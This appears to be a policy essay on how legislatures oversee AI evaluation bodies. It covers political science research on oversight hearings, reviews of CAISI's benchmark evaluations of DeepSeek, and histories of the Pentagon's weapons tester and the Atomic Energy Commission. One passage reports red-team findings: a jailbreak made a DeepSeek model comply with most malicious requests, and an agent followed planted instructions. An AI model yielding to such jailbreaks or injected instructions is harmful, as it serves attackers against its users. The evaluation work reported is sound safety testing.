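The political scientist Joel Aberbach found that congressional oversight of agencies increased markedly in the 1970s and 1980s. MacDonald (2023) recounts that Aberbach attributed much of Congress's knowledge of agencies to experienced committee staff with contacts inside them, and that he found committees still holding many hearings in the late 1990s. In the more recent Congresses that Feinstein examined, committees held a median of 221 critical hearings a year in the House and 82 in the Senate.

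Political conflict explains part of the variation in how often committees hold oversight hearings. McGrath (2012), in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, counted days of oversight hearings for 40 standing committees between 1947 and 2006. Committees averaged about 22 a year, with a range of 0 to 417. The count could exceed 365 because he counted hearings held on the same day separately. He then used voting records to place each committee's middle member and the president on the same political scale.

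When the president's opponents controlled a House committee, doubling its ideological distance from the president, from 0.4 to 0.8, was associated with an increase from 25 to 39 hearing days a year. When the president's own party controlled the committee, greater distance was associated with fewer hearings. McGrath used the president's position as a stand-in for each agency's because nobody had measured the agencies' own views over the whole period. His results therefore show that committees respond to disagreement with the president, not that they respond when an agency departs from its mandate. An evaluation body that departed from its mandate in a way its committee liked might never face a hearing.

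Committees sometimes question administrations of their own party. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) studied the periods just after a president of Congress's own party replaces one from the other party. In those periods, committees held as many oversight hearings as they did under divided government, and concentrated on agencies that shared their views. They apparently aimed to undo the previous president's policies with the new administration's help. A burst of hearings about an evaluation body after a change of government could therefore be an attempt to change its mandate rather than enforce it.

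Hearings are only the public part of oversight. *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, by Lowande, draws on agencies' own logs of letters and calls from legislators, and reports that most oversight consists of individual members contacting agencies in private. Lowande used the change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama to test whether legislators contacted agencies more once they disagreed with the people running them. Disagreement made little difference, while legislators' committee roles and the narrow interests of their districts mattered much more.

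Lowande suggests that legislators behave differently without an audience, which would explain why his results differ from McGrath's. This is fairly good news about legislators' motives but less good for AI testing, since few constituents will write to their representative about a neglected safety test.

### Staff and experience

Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, point out that even letters and hearings take resources and expertise. McGrath measured a committee's expertise by the average number of terms its members had served on it, and found that more experienced committees held more hearings. By a rough calculation from his estimates, the increase for each extra term was about seven percentage points larger when the president's opponents ran the committee.

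Once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between committees, however, experience was associated with fewer hearings under a friendly president. Expertise seems to help legislators who already want to investigate, but it doesn't seem to make others want to. Length of service is a crude measure of expertise, since a member could spend ten years on a science committee without learning how to judge a test of an AI model.

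In a 2016 study of executive orders, Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found that presidents issued fewer orders when the other party controlled Congress, but only from about the middle of the twentieth century, after Congress had expanded its staff and resources. Many other changes in American government over the same years could also explain the difference, but the result fits the view that a legislature's formal powers restrain an executive only if the legislature has enough staff to use them. For oversight of an AI evaluation body, this would favour hiring a few technical specialists for the overseeing committee before giving the committee new powers.

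### More committees, less influence

The theory of multiple principals predicts that overseers will leave work to one another. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) tested a related idea with a survey about political influence over federal agencies. The sample covered nearly 2,000 senior officials in 128 agencies and bureaus (Vanderbilt University, 2014). They found that the more committees an agency had to deal with, the less influence Congress had over its policies relative to the president.

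The link between more complex oversight and reduced congressional influence remained after the researchers allowed for how complicated an agency is and how much it matters to the president, according to a summary by CSDI (2014), a Vanderbilt research centre. Complicated agencies attract more committees and might be harder to control anyway. Agencies that matter a great deal to the president might also be harder to control, since the White House would watch them closely. Clinton (2013), in *More complex congressional oversight over government agencies means reduced influence*, suggests free-riding as a possible cause of the link.

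Having more committees oversee an agency can give more legislators a chance to win something for their constituents, even as Congress loses the ability to act together (LSE 2013). This makes the problem hard to fix, because the members who would have to give up a committee's access are the ones who benefit from it.

The study measures officials' impressions, not their decisions, and it concerns a Congress facing a president of the other party. It also conflicts with Feinstein's advice that several committees should share responsibility for each agency. Feinstein found that a committee whose views differ from those of the whole chamber holds fewer hearings, partly because a hearing might prompt the chamber to pass a law the committee dislikes. If that committee has sole responsibility for an agency, no other committee will hold hearings in its place.

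Both findings could be right, since extra committees might hold more hearings and still leave Congress with less influence if each committee asked for something different. Feinstein did not test shared responsibility directly, so the survey is the stronger evidence about influence. For an evaluation body, a sensible compromise would be a lead committee whose members reflect the whole legislature, with other committees free to act if the lead committee does not.

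### Overseers who do not oversee

In 2015, Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc argued that principals often do not want to know what their agents are doing, although most principal-agent research assumes that they do. They called this problem forum drift, where a forum is whoever is entitled to ask an agency for an explanation.

Some American data fit this description. In Feinstein's data, about 64% of criticisms led to no hearing within a year. Napolio and Rezaee (2023) found that legislators take part in only a quarter of their own committees' hearings, and in an even smaller share of those involving an inspector general. The lower participation is odd if members want information, because inspectors general investigate agencies as their job and politicians of both parties praise their work.

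Neither figure proves neglect, because many criticisms are minor and a committee may reasonably let two well-prepared members ask the questions. Committees also sometimes deliberately leave an agency alone, choosing their targets strategically. Feinstein's example is the House subcommittee that questioned the road safety agency in 2002. It was also responsible for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but held no hearing on the commission that year, although consumer groups were criticising it heavily.

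Legislators can also stay silent because they haven't been told about a problem. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes an investigation of US Customs and Border Protection over misconduct connected with a Facebook group. The agency had known about the misconduct for years before the public learned of the group. Committees need better sources, such as a whistleblower channel, to learn what an agency doesn't disclose, but those that ignore reports they already have need a reason to read them. A study of forum drift at an evaluation body should therefore first establish what information its overseers had received and when.

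### Hearings are not random

All these studies share two difficulties. Committees choose which agencies to question, so those agencies differ from the rest. Agencies also anticipate their overseers' reactions, so oversight may have most of its effect before anyone can record it.

Studies of hearings can badly underestimate the effect of oversight when agencies correct problems in anticipation of a hearing. Suppose that 100 evaluation bodies neglect their biological tests, and 80 of them resume the tests before any committee acts because they fear a hearing. Committees then question the other 20 at hearings, and 5 of those resume. A researcher who looked only at hearings would conclude that they work a quarter of the time, though oversight had corrected 85 of the 100 bodies. Feinstein acknowledges that his estimate may be too low for this reason.

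Researchers also struggle to measure how well agencies perform. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* notes that one of the main obstacles in the field is the lack of a measure of results that can be compared across agencies, and that surveys of officials cover only some programmes and years. Good performance is at least as hard to define in AI testing.

Large datasets can show that political control is common and that hearings probably help a little on average, but they reveal little about any one small agency. To detect an effect as large as Feinstein's with the usual 80% reliability, a researcher would need about 630 criticisms that led to hearings and 630 that did not. His data contain about 656 criticisms a year for the entire federal government, and an evaluation body founded in 2023 will not accumulate enough even over decades. CAISI also differs from most of the agencies in these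 studies because the executive created it without a statute. Earlier research that Feinstein cites suggests that presidents usually design such agencies to maximise their own control.

The FTC study's method of tracking the mix of an agency's work over time is more practical. If AISI published the subject and date of each test, a researcher could see whether the share of cyber tests rose after ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. An increase would not prove that ministers caused it, because AI models were also getting better at hacking, and a conscientious institute would have tested that more anyway. But institutes in other countries faced the same improvement under different ministers, so if AISI's share rose much faster than theirs, the change in its instructions would be a more likely explanation.

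## Studies of public attention and expert communities

Legislators have more reason to check an agency when voters care about its work, and can do so more easily when they understand that work. In *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* (1986), William Gormley used these two conditions to predict who decides a regulatory question. He called a question salient if it affects many people in a significant way, and complex if it raises factual issues that generalists and lay people cannot settle. Later researchers usually measure salience by public and media attention, which is easier to count.

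| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | "Hearing room": politicians, campaigners and journalists dominate | "Operating room": politicians get involved but depend on professionals |
| Low salience | "Street level": junior officials settle matters with the firms they deal with | "Board room": senior officials settle matters with business |

AI as a whole is highly salient, but the testing of AI models mostly belongs in the "board room" category, for complex issues that get little public attention. The news covers chatbots and job losses but not how many hours AISI spent on a biological test, and an MP has no easy way to judge how good a test was. A frightening finding can move testing into the "operating room" category, for issues that are both complex and salient, for a few weeks. Politicians then get involved, but the subject is no easier for them to understand.

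*Salience, Complexity, and the Legislative Direction of Regulatory Bureaucracies* (Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner 2003) tested Gormley's two conditions and found that members of Congress tried harder to direct regulatory agencies through legislation when an issue was salient, and less hard when it was complex. Public alarm about AI should therefore lead to more bills, but fewer than the same alarm about a simpler subject would. The study measured what legislators attempted, so it cannot show that their efforts improved the agencies' work.

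Business has a large advantage when the public isn't paying attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules, and political parties mostly stayed out of the issue. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributed this to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference to their expertise, more than to campaign donations. Managers had a harder time getting their way on executive pay, which makes voters angry.

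AI developers have the same kind of expertise, and they also control access to the models. But Culpepper studied company law in a few countries, where managers largely agreed on what they wanted. AI companies compete with one another, and some may welcome strict tests that their rivals would find harder to pass.

### How attention changes an agency's mistakes

Public attention can lead an agency to decide faster, rather than simply to work harder. The best evidence comes from Daniel Carpenter's research on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The longer the FDA studies a drug, the more it learns, but the longer patients wait. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter analysed the review times of 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs faster when the disease they treated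 had received more media coverage, or when the richest organisation representing patients with that disease was wealthier.

Some of this may be good policy, since the press gives more coverage to deadly diseases, and patients with those diseases are most at risk from delay. It is harder to justify moving faster for patients whose organisation is wealthy, since equally sick patients could then wait longer because their organisation raised less money.

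Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history that draws heavily on archives, explains the FDA's behaviour through its reputation. An agency has several audiences, including politicians, companies, doctors and scientists, and their beliefs about its abilities affect how much power it has. The FDA gained a great deal from the case of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it. She became a national hero once the danger was public, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962.

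Public attention appears to make an agency avoid the mistakes that the public can see. Reporters can find the victims of a dangerous drug that an agency approved, but the families of people who die because a good drug was delayed seldom know that it might have saved them. An agency that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to be too cautious. The FDA sped up access to AIDS drugs in the 1980s, when activists made the deaths of waiting patients visible.

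Public attention may also make an agency careless about mistakes that its audience can't see. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before an official deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. A hurried review was much harder to notice than a missed deadline, which anyone could see. FDA staff disputed the data behind this finding, so it is weaker evidence than the study of review times.

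An evaluation body's most visible mistake is probably to report that a model's safeguards are strong just before a student breaks them. An unnecessary warning is much less visible, and failing to run a test is less visible still. After a widely reported cyberattack, a body that cares about its reputation would benefit from expanding its cyber tests, and could quietly move staff from biology to do so. Its overseers might be pleased with the expansion and never ask whether other teams had lost staff.

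Research on how agencies respond to criticism supports the same conclusion. Moshe Maor and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan found in 2013 that threats to the FDA's reputation affected the pace of its enforcement. Their *Responsive Change* (2016) extended the argument to how much work an agency produces. These studies suggest that criticism can change an agency's work as well as its public statements. But an evaluation body can work faster and produce more by making each test shorter.

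Agencies also choose which criticism to answer. Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013) studied public statements by Israel's banking regulator and found that it tended to stay silent on subjects where it had a strong reputation and to respond where its reputation was weaker. A committee should therefore not take an evaluation body's silence as an admission, or a prompt reply as evidence that it has fixed the problem.

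### Experts as monitors

Expert communities can watch an agency's work even if the public has lost interest. Carl Friedrich argued in 1940 that officials who use technical knowledge answer partly to fellow specialists, who can tell when they have ignored it. Herman Finer replied in 1941 that officials should not judge their own conduct and that elected politicians must be able to correct them. Both arguments apply to AI testing. A tester who wants the respect of other security researchers has a good reason not to sign a sloppy report, but only if those researchers can read it. Testers also tend to earn more respect from their peers for new discoveries than for dull tests.

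Advisory committees give outside experts a formal role. Balla and Wright (2001), in *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied a council that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on drinking water. Its membership reflected the interests that had been active when Congress wrote the law. They concluded that Congress can use such committees to keep information flowing from the groups it cares about. These committees help legislators only if the right groups were active at that stage, but the people whom a future AI model might harm don't have a lobby.

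An agency might also set up a committee just to share the blame for decisions it has already made. Lavertu and Weimer (2011) examined this possibility in the FDA's decisions on drugs and medical devices. Their results suggested that the committees supplied expertise and influenced the agency's decisions. The FDA can still overrule its advisers, and Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that it disagreed with about 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA chose the more restrictive option, as Carpenter's account of visible mistakes would predict.

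Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the FDA's accountability for AI medical devices as strong. The FDA's advisory committees meet in public, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and can recall products. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgements. The devices are mostly narrow systems that FDA reviewers can still assess, and none of those authorised by early 2025 used generative AI. If AISI had an advisory committee, its public meetings would have to leave out the most important details.

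Outsiders can also repeat the work if a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then download and run the model.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI's reports on them are a good test of what outside checking can achieve. The first report came out on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some public and some private.

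The largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An AI agent built on that DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in its data as one built on the American models.

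Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in the same release that "American AI dominates", but that depends on the American model. In scores CAISI later published for the same models on eight capability tests, the American lead came mainly from GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are private. DeepSeek V3.1 did better than OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss, on six of the tests, including a software engineering test on which it scored 55% and gpt-oss 43%. Some of the other differences were only a few points.

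The release also stated that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates are less dramatic, as *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek models did so in 5% of their English answers and 12% of their Chinese answers, against 2–3% for the American models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* notes that CAISI had to design this test itself because no standard one existed. The results therefore depend heavily on CAISI's choice of questions.

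In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek a political "hit piece". He makes open AI models with few restrictions, so he has an interest in the dispute. His best point was that outsiders could not reproduce results from private benchmarks. He also objected that NIST had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and its downloaded models, which need not send data anywhere. Readers could check whether a downloaded model sends data by running it on their own computer and monitoring the network.

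Other parts of his critique were wrong or beside the point. He wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but NIST listed gpt-oss, an open model. He also spent much of the essay showing that the downloaded models contained no spyware, though the release had not claimed they did. A legislator reading the essay would have needed an expert to separate the good objection from the bad ones.

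### Eight months behind, or three to six?

The second evaluation was more technical. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that a new model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The method finds the values that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for solving a task that other models fail. CAISI then converted θ to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged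 DeepSeek V4 to be similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the size of the gap to three of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
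| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |

All three benchmark results are hard to check. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only part of the cyber benchmark and estimated the rest. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another programming language, is CAISI's own private benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the public leaderboard's.

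CAISI's weighting also makes the three disputed benchmarks more important. It gave the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. Cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table, so the three disputed benchmarks would carry half the total weight across these nine tests. By a crude average, Opus 4.6 leads by about 5 percentage points if every benchmark counts equally and by about 8 if every subject does. Neither choice is dishonest, since a reader worried about cyberattacks might want the cyber benchmark to count for more than one of several mathematics tests.

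CAISI stated that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which would rule out choosing them to make DeepSeek look bad. Outsiders would find this easier to believe if CAISI published a dated list before each evaluation. By July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a new cyber benchmark, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). There may be good reasons for the change, but it makes the May and July estimates harder to compare.

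Brand and Lambert also compared CAISI's result with Epoch AI's index, which uses a similar statistical method on other benchmarks and put the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months. They thought the test setups for both measures were too simple, because neither gave models the specialised coding software that developers train them to use. But Brand thought open models were close to the frontier, while Lambert thought they were further behind.

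CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data put its model level with American models about two months old, but DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's own estimate was eight months, so the actual disagreement was small enough for a different choice of tests to explain.

### A second government's results

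AISI provided a partial check from another government in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported AISI's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on different tasks. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, the model did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. It did much worse on a simulated attack on a corporate network, where it fell behind a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it came out. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

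These results cover only cyber skills, so they can't confirm or refute CAISI's overall figure. The two bodies' findings on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, are easier to compare. CAISI judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion from its short tasks. Because the two teams used different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either report alone.

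The teams still have some things in common. CAISI ran its tests with Inspect, a software package that AISI publishes, so a flaw in the package could affect both. AISI also acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not tuned its setup for their best performance. Brand and Lambert made a similar complaint about CAISI. If both governments' testers make the same simplifying assumption, comparing their results will not reveal it.

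### What outsiders could not check

| Part of CAISI's work | Can outsiders repeat it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public science and mathematics tests | Yes | Settings can change the scores |
| CTF-Archive | Mostly | CAISI estimated part of DeepSeek V4's score |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Only those with access to the hidden questions | CAISI scored it differently |
| PortBench | No | Private tasks |
| CAISI's own hijacking and safeguard tests | No | Private scenarios and requests |
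| Tests of American models with safeguards switched off | No | The public cannot get these versions |

Private tests have an advantage because developers can inflate a model's score on public tests by training it on the questions. DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests that its developer had not reported. This could be because it was trained on public questions or because it is worse at the skills those other tests measure, and outsiders who cannot see the tasks cannot tell which.

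Outsiders can check a test even when its owner keeps it secret. ARC Prize's *Results* gives many companies' models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. If CAISI published its ARC-AGI-2 scores by the foundation's method as well as its own, readers could compare them directly with the foundation's scores. CAISI could also let AISI or a university run PortBench under a confidentiality agreement.

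The American scores in the comparison are harder for outsiders to check. For its July report, CAISI tested the abilities of several American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, but only the developers can supply those versions of the American ones. It would therefore be easier for an outsider to show that CAISI had scored a Chinese model too low than that it had scored an American model too high.

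CAISI has a stake in the comparison. The tasks it lists on its website include representing American interests abroad and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The 2025 evaluation also responded to a presidential instruction to study Chinese models, so CAISI was not acting outside its mandate. Some of its findings were unwelcome to American companies. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it later called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release. The stronger objections from Hartford and from Brand and Lambert concerned CAISI's choice of tests and how it presented the results. None of these critics showed that it had reported a false score.

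Outside critics could also check only what CAISI chose to publish. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July, a month after CAISI's assessments reportedly stopped appearing, so the halt either ended or did not apply to that Chinese model. Critics could learn nothing from the report about CAISI's unpublished tests of American models.

### When the experts agree too much

Expert communities can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. In a 2014 chapter on the financial crisis, James Kwak argued that regulators can come to share an industry's outlook without bribes or promises of jobs, which he called *cultural capture*. Regulators may give bankers' arguments more credit because they see bankers as people like themselves, admire their status and know them socially. Cultural capture is hard to prove, since a regulator might agree with an industry because the industry is right.

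AI testing could be especially vulnerable because people with the right skills can move between a government institute, a developer and a research group that depends on the developer's goodwill or on the same funders. If an evaluation body recruits its staff, advisers and outside reviewers from that circle, they may share blind spots even though they appear to be three separate checks. They might all consider spectacular dangers more worth testing than dull ones. A reviewer from the same circle would notice a badly run test but might not ask why the body chose it.

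Excluding everyone with ties to the field would leave few people able to judge the work. A better review panel would mix AI specialists with experts who have less to gain from the industry, such as statisticians, hospital safety investigators and people who audit secret government programmes. The outside experts would know less about AI models, but they could ask whether the sample was large enough or why a test had stopped early. Members should declare who funds them and where they have applied for jobs. The panel should also include people who disagree, as the DeepSeek dispute shows. Hartford was biased and made mistakes, but his complaint about private benchmarks was a good one.

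### Public concern and what it has produced

Surveys show widespread concern about AI. In June 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a survey that spring by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. In Britain, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025.

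People are less sure about relying on governments. Pew found in 2025 that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, while only about half wanted the government to do it. Those answers suggest that letting outside experts check an institute's work could make the public more willing to believe its results. They don't measure trust in CAISI or AISI, since respondents might see a government institute staffed by researchers as part of the government or as a group of independent experts.

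These surveys also predate the most dramatic events of 2026, and they measure opinions about AI, not attention to AI testing. Someone can be very worried about AI without knowing that her government tests it. Legislators can please her with a speech about AI in general, and she will have no reason to ask whether anyone has read the test records.

Attention has led to some action, including more money for AISI, letters from Commons committees and a House bill on CAISI. But CAISI's own budget stayed flat for three years while concern was high, and neither larger budgets nor letters to ministers let outsiders check a test. Culpepper's argument suggests that the details of any new law will matter most after news coverage fades, when developers will still be represented in discussions. Legislators could use a period of high attention to create rights that outlast it, such as an auditor's right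 to see test records, so that they would not have to wait for another frightening finding before they could investigate.

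## Histories of comparable testing and oversight bodies

Legislators can write a right to oversight into law and still lose it in practice when a government finds it inconvenient. AI evaluation bodies are too new to show how such rights hold up over decades, so the best evidence comes from older institutions.

Each of the four cases shares a difficult feature with AI testing. The Pentagon's weapons tester publishes reports of problems with equipment that its own department wants to buy. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the nuclear industry and keep it safe. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is a small group of experts whose only output is judgements. The American and British intelligence committees oversee work that they mostly can't describe in public. All four cases are well documented partly because something went wrong, so they can show how such arrangements fail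 but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### The Pentagon's weapons tester

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. According to a letter from members of Congress released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office after scandals over poorly tested weapons, such as the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services carry out the tests, and DOT&E judges whether the tests are realistic and whether the weapon works. Officials told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that DOT&E has no power to stop a weapon that fails.

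The law gives Congress several ways to monitor the office. According to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president chooses the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time, but must tell both houses why. No such rule applied to CAISI's director in April 2026. The founding law also required the director's reports on major weapons to reach Congress "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary of Defense received them. The Secretary could only add comments. A similar rule for AI testing would let a committee see findings before a minister could soften them.

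The director must also send Congress an annual report. If the report is classified, Congress must receive an unclassified version at the same time. Under President Biden, the Pentagon tried to mark the reports as "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not secret. It gave up after a public backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. In December 2022 Congress passed a requirement for a version without any such controls.

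In 2016 Congress set an end date for the annual report requirement. It extended the end date twice, then removed it in December 2021. Without that last change, the requirement would have expired on January 31, 2026.

The cuts began in May 2025, when the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop work that was redundant or not required by law. The positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The lawmakers' letter, also citing GAO, gives a starting figure of 126, so the two totals probably count different posts. The office's budget fell by almost 80%.

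The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 within a year, though GAO found that several factors contributed. Some of the remaining staff had to cover kinds of warfare they knew little about. For about two months they also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data. The office had lost the senior civilians who could deal with military leaders on fairly equal terms. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes but concluded that they had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults.

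The law did not prevent most of this, because it specified the director's duties in more detail than the resources for carrying them out. It also left gaps in what the office had to examine. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6m in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the weapons the Pentagon buys through a faster procedure. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using that procedure. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to cover them.

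Congress responded in December 2025 with a law that required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. It also barred him from cutting seven named testing programmes before October 2027 unless he first sent Congress a plan and waited 30 days. The administration then proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds. A requirement to request "enough" money is hard to enforce when the official who wants the cut also decides how much is enough.

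### Removing the weapons reports

DOT&E still published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), but the report is dated March, after the statutory deadline of January 31. On July 30, 2026, the director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to holders of a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised to keep the public informed "to the maximum extent possible".

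The security argument is a poor reason to withdraw reports that anyone could have copied for years, though it is reasonable in principle, since several harmless facts can together reveal a weakness. The Pentagon also failed to remove the reports fully. On August 17, anyone who knew the web addresses could still open many of the files, according to the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that then posted its own copies. When officials briefly took the reports offline after the attacks of September 11, 2001, they still gave news organisations printed copies.

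Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on August 12. They asked him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts, and to answer 26 questions within two weeks. One question was whether the armed services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes to drop from the oversight list. Each was the senior Democrat on an armed services subcommittee, as Military Times noted, but Republicans ran the committees, so the two could not compel him to answer.

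POGO argued that the removal appeared to break two laws, but the legal position is less clear. The first law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified report, and taking old reports off a website doesn't break that duty. The second requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress online, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", according to GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It exempts information that the Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. The Pentagon's statement, as The Straits Times quoted it, mentioned no such decision, so the removal may well have been unlawful. But Hegseth could probably have used the exemption, and could still try to.

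Even a clear breach would be hard to remedy. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out that Congress cannot enforce its laws against an executive that disobeys them. It has to use budgets, investigations or impeachment, all of which need a majority that wants to act. Congress may soon have one, because Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take over the committees in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

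A statutory duty to publish was therefore not enough by itself to make this executive publish. It did make secrecy harder to defend, because critics could point to a specific legal text and GAO could measure the cuts against statutory duties. Neither is possible for CAISI, which has no founding statute. A stronger law would not let the executive alone decide when an exemption applies. Congress is also entitled to a version of each report that needs no safeguarding, so a committee could post it on its website the day it arrived.

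DOT&E has a large advantage over an AI evaluation body because it tests weapons that its own government is paying for. A manufacturer that refused a test would risk losing its customer, while an AI developer may lose very little by refusing a CAISI test.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress founded the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take control of American nuclear work from the army. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC to continue making weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from radiation. *History*, by the AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains these duties and also describes the difficulty of keeping reactors safe without imposing requirements so heavy that they stopped the industry from growing.

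Congress had strong formal powers to monitor the AEC. A single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, handled all legislation on the subject. It had its own expert staff and access to secrets, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Having one committee avoided the risk in Gailmard's model of multiple principals, where several committees may leave the work to one another. But the joint committee's leaders wanted nuclear power to succeed, and in the 1950s some of them thought the AEC was moving too slowly.

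The committee was sympathetic to the commission but could still be a tough overseer when the commission withheld information from it. In 1956, the AEC's own safety advisers doubted that anyone knew enough to operate a planned experimental reactor near Detroit safely. The commission allowed construction anyway and withheld the advisers' report. Congress learned of their doubts only when a commissioner revealed them to a different congressional committee. Clinton Anderson, the joint committee's chairman, was furious, and in 1957 Congress wrote the advisory group into law and created a lasting requirement that it publish its reports on reactors.

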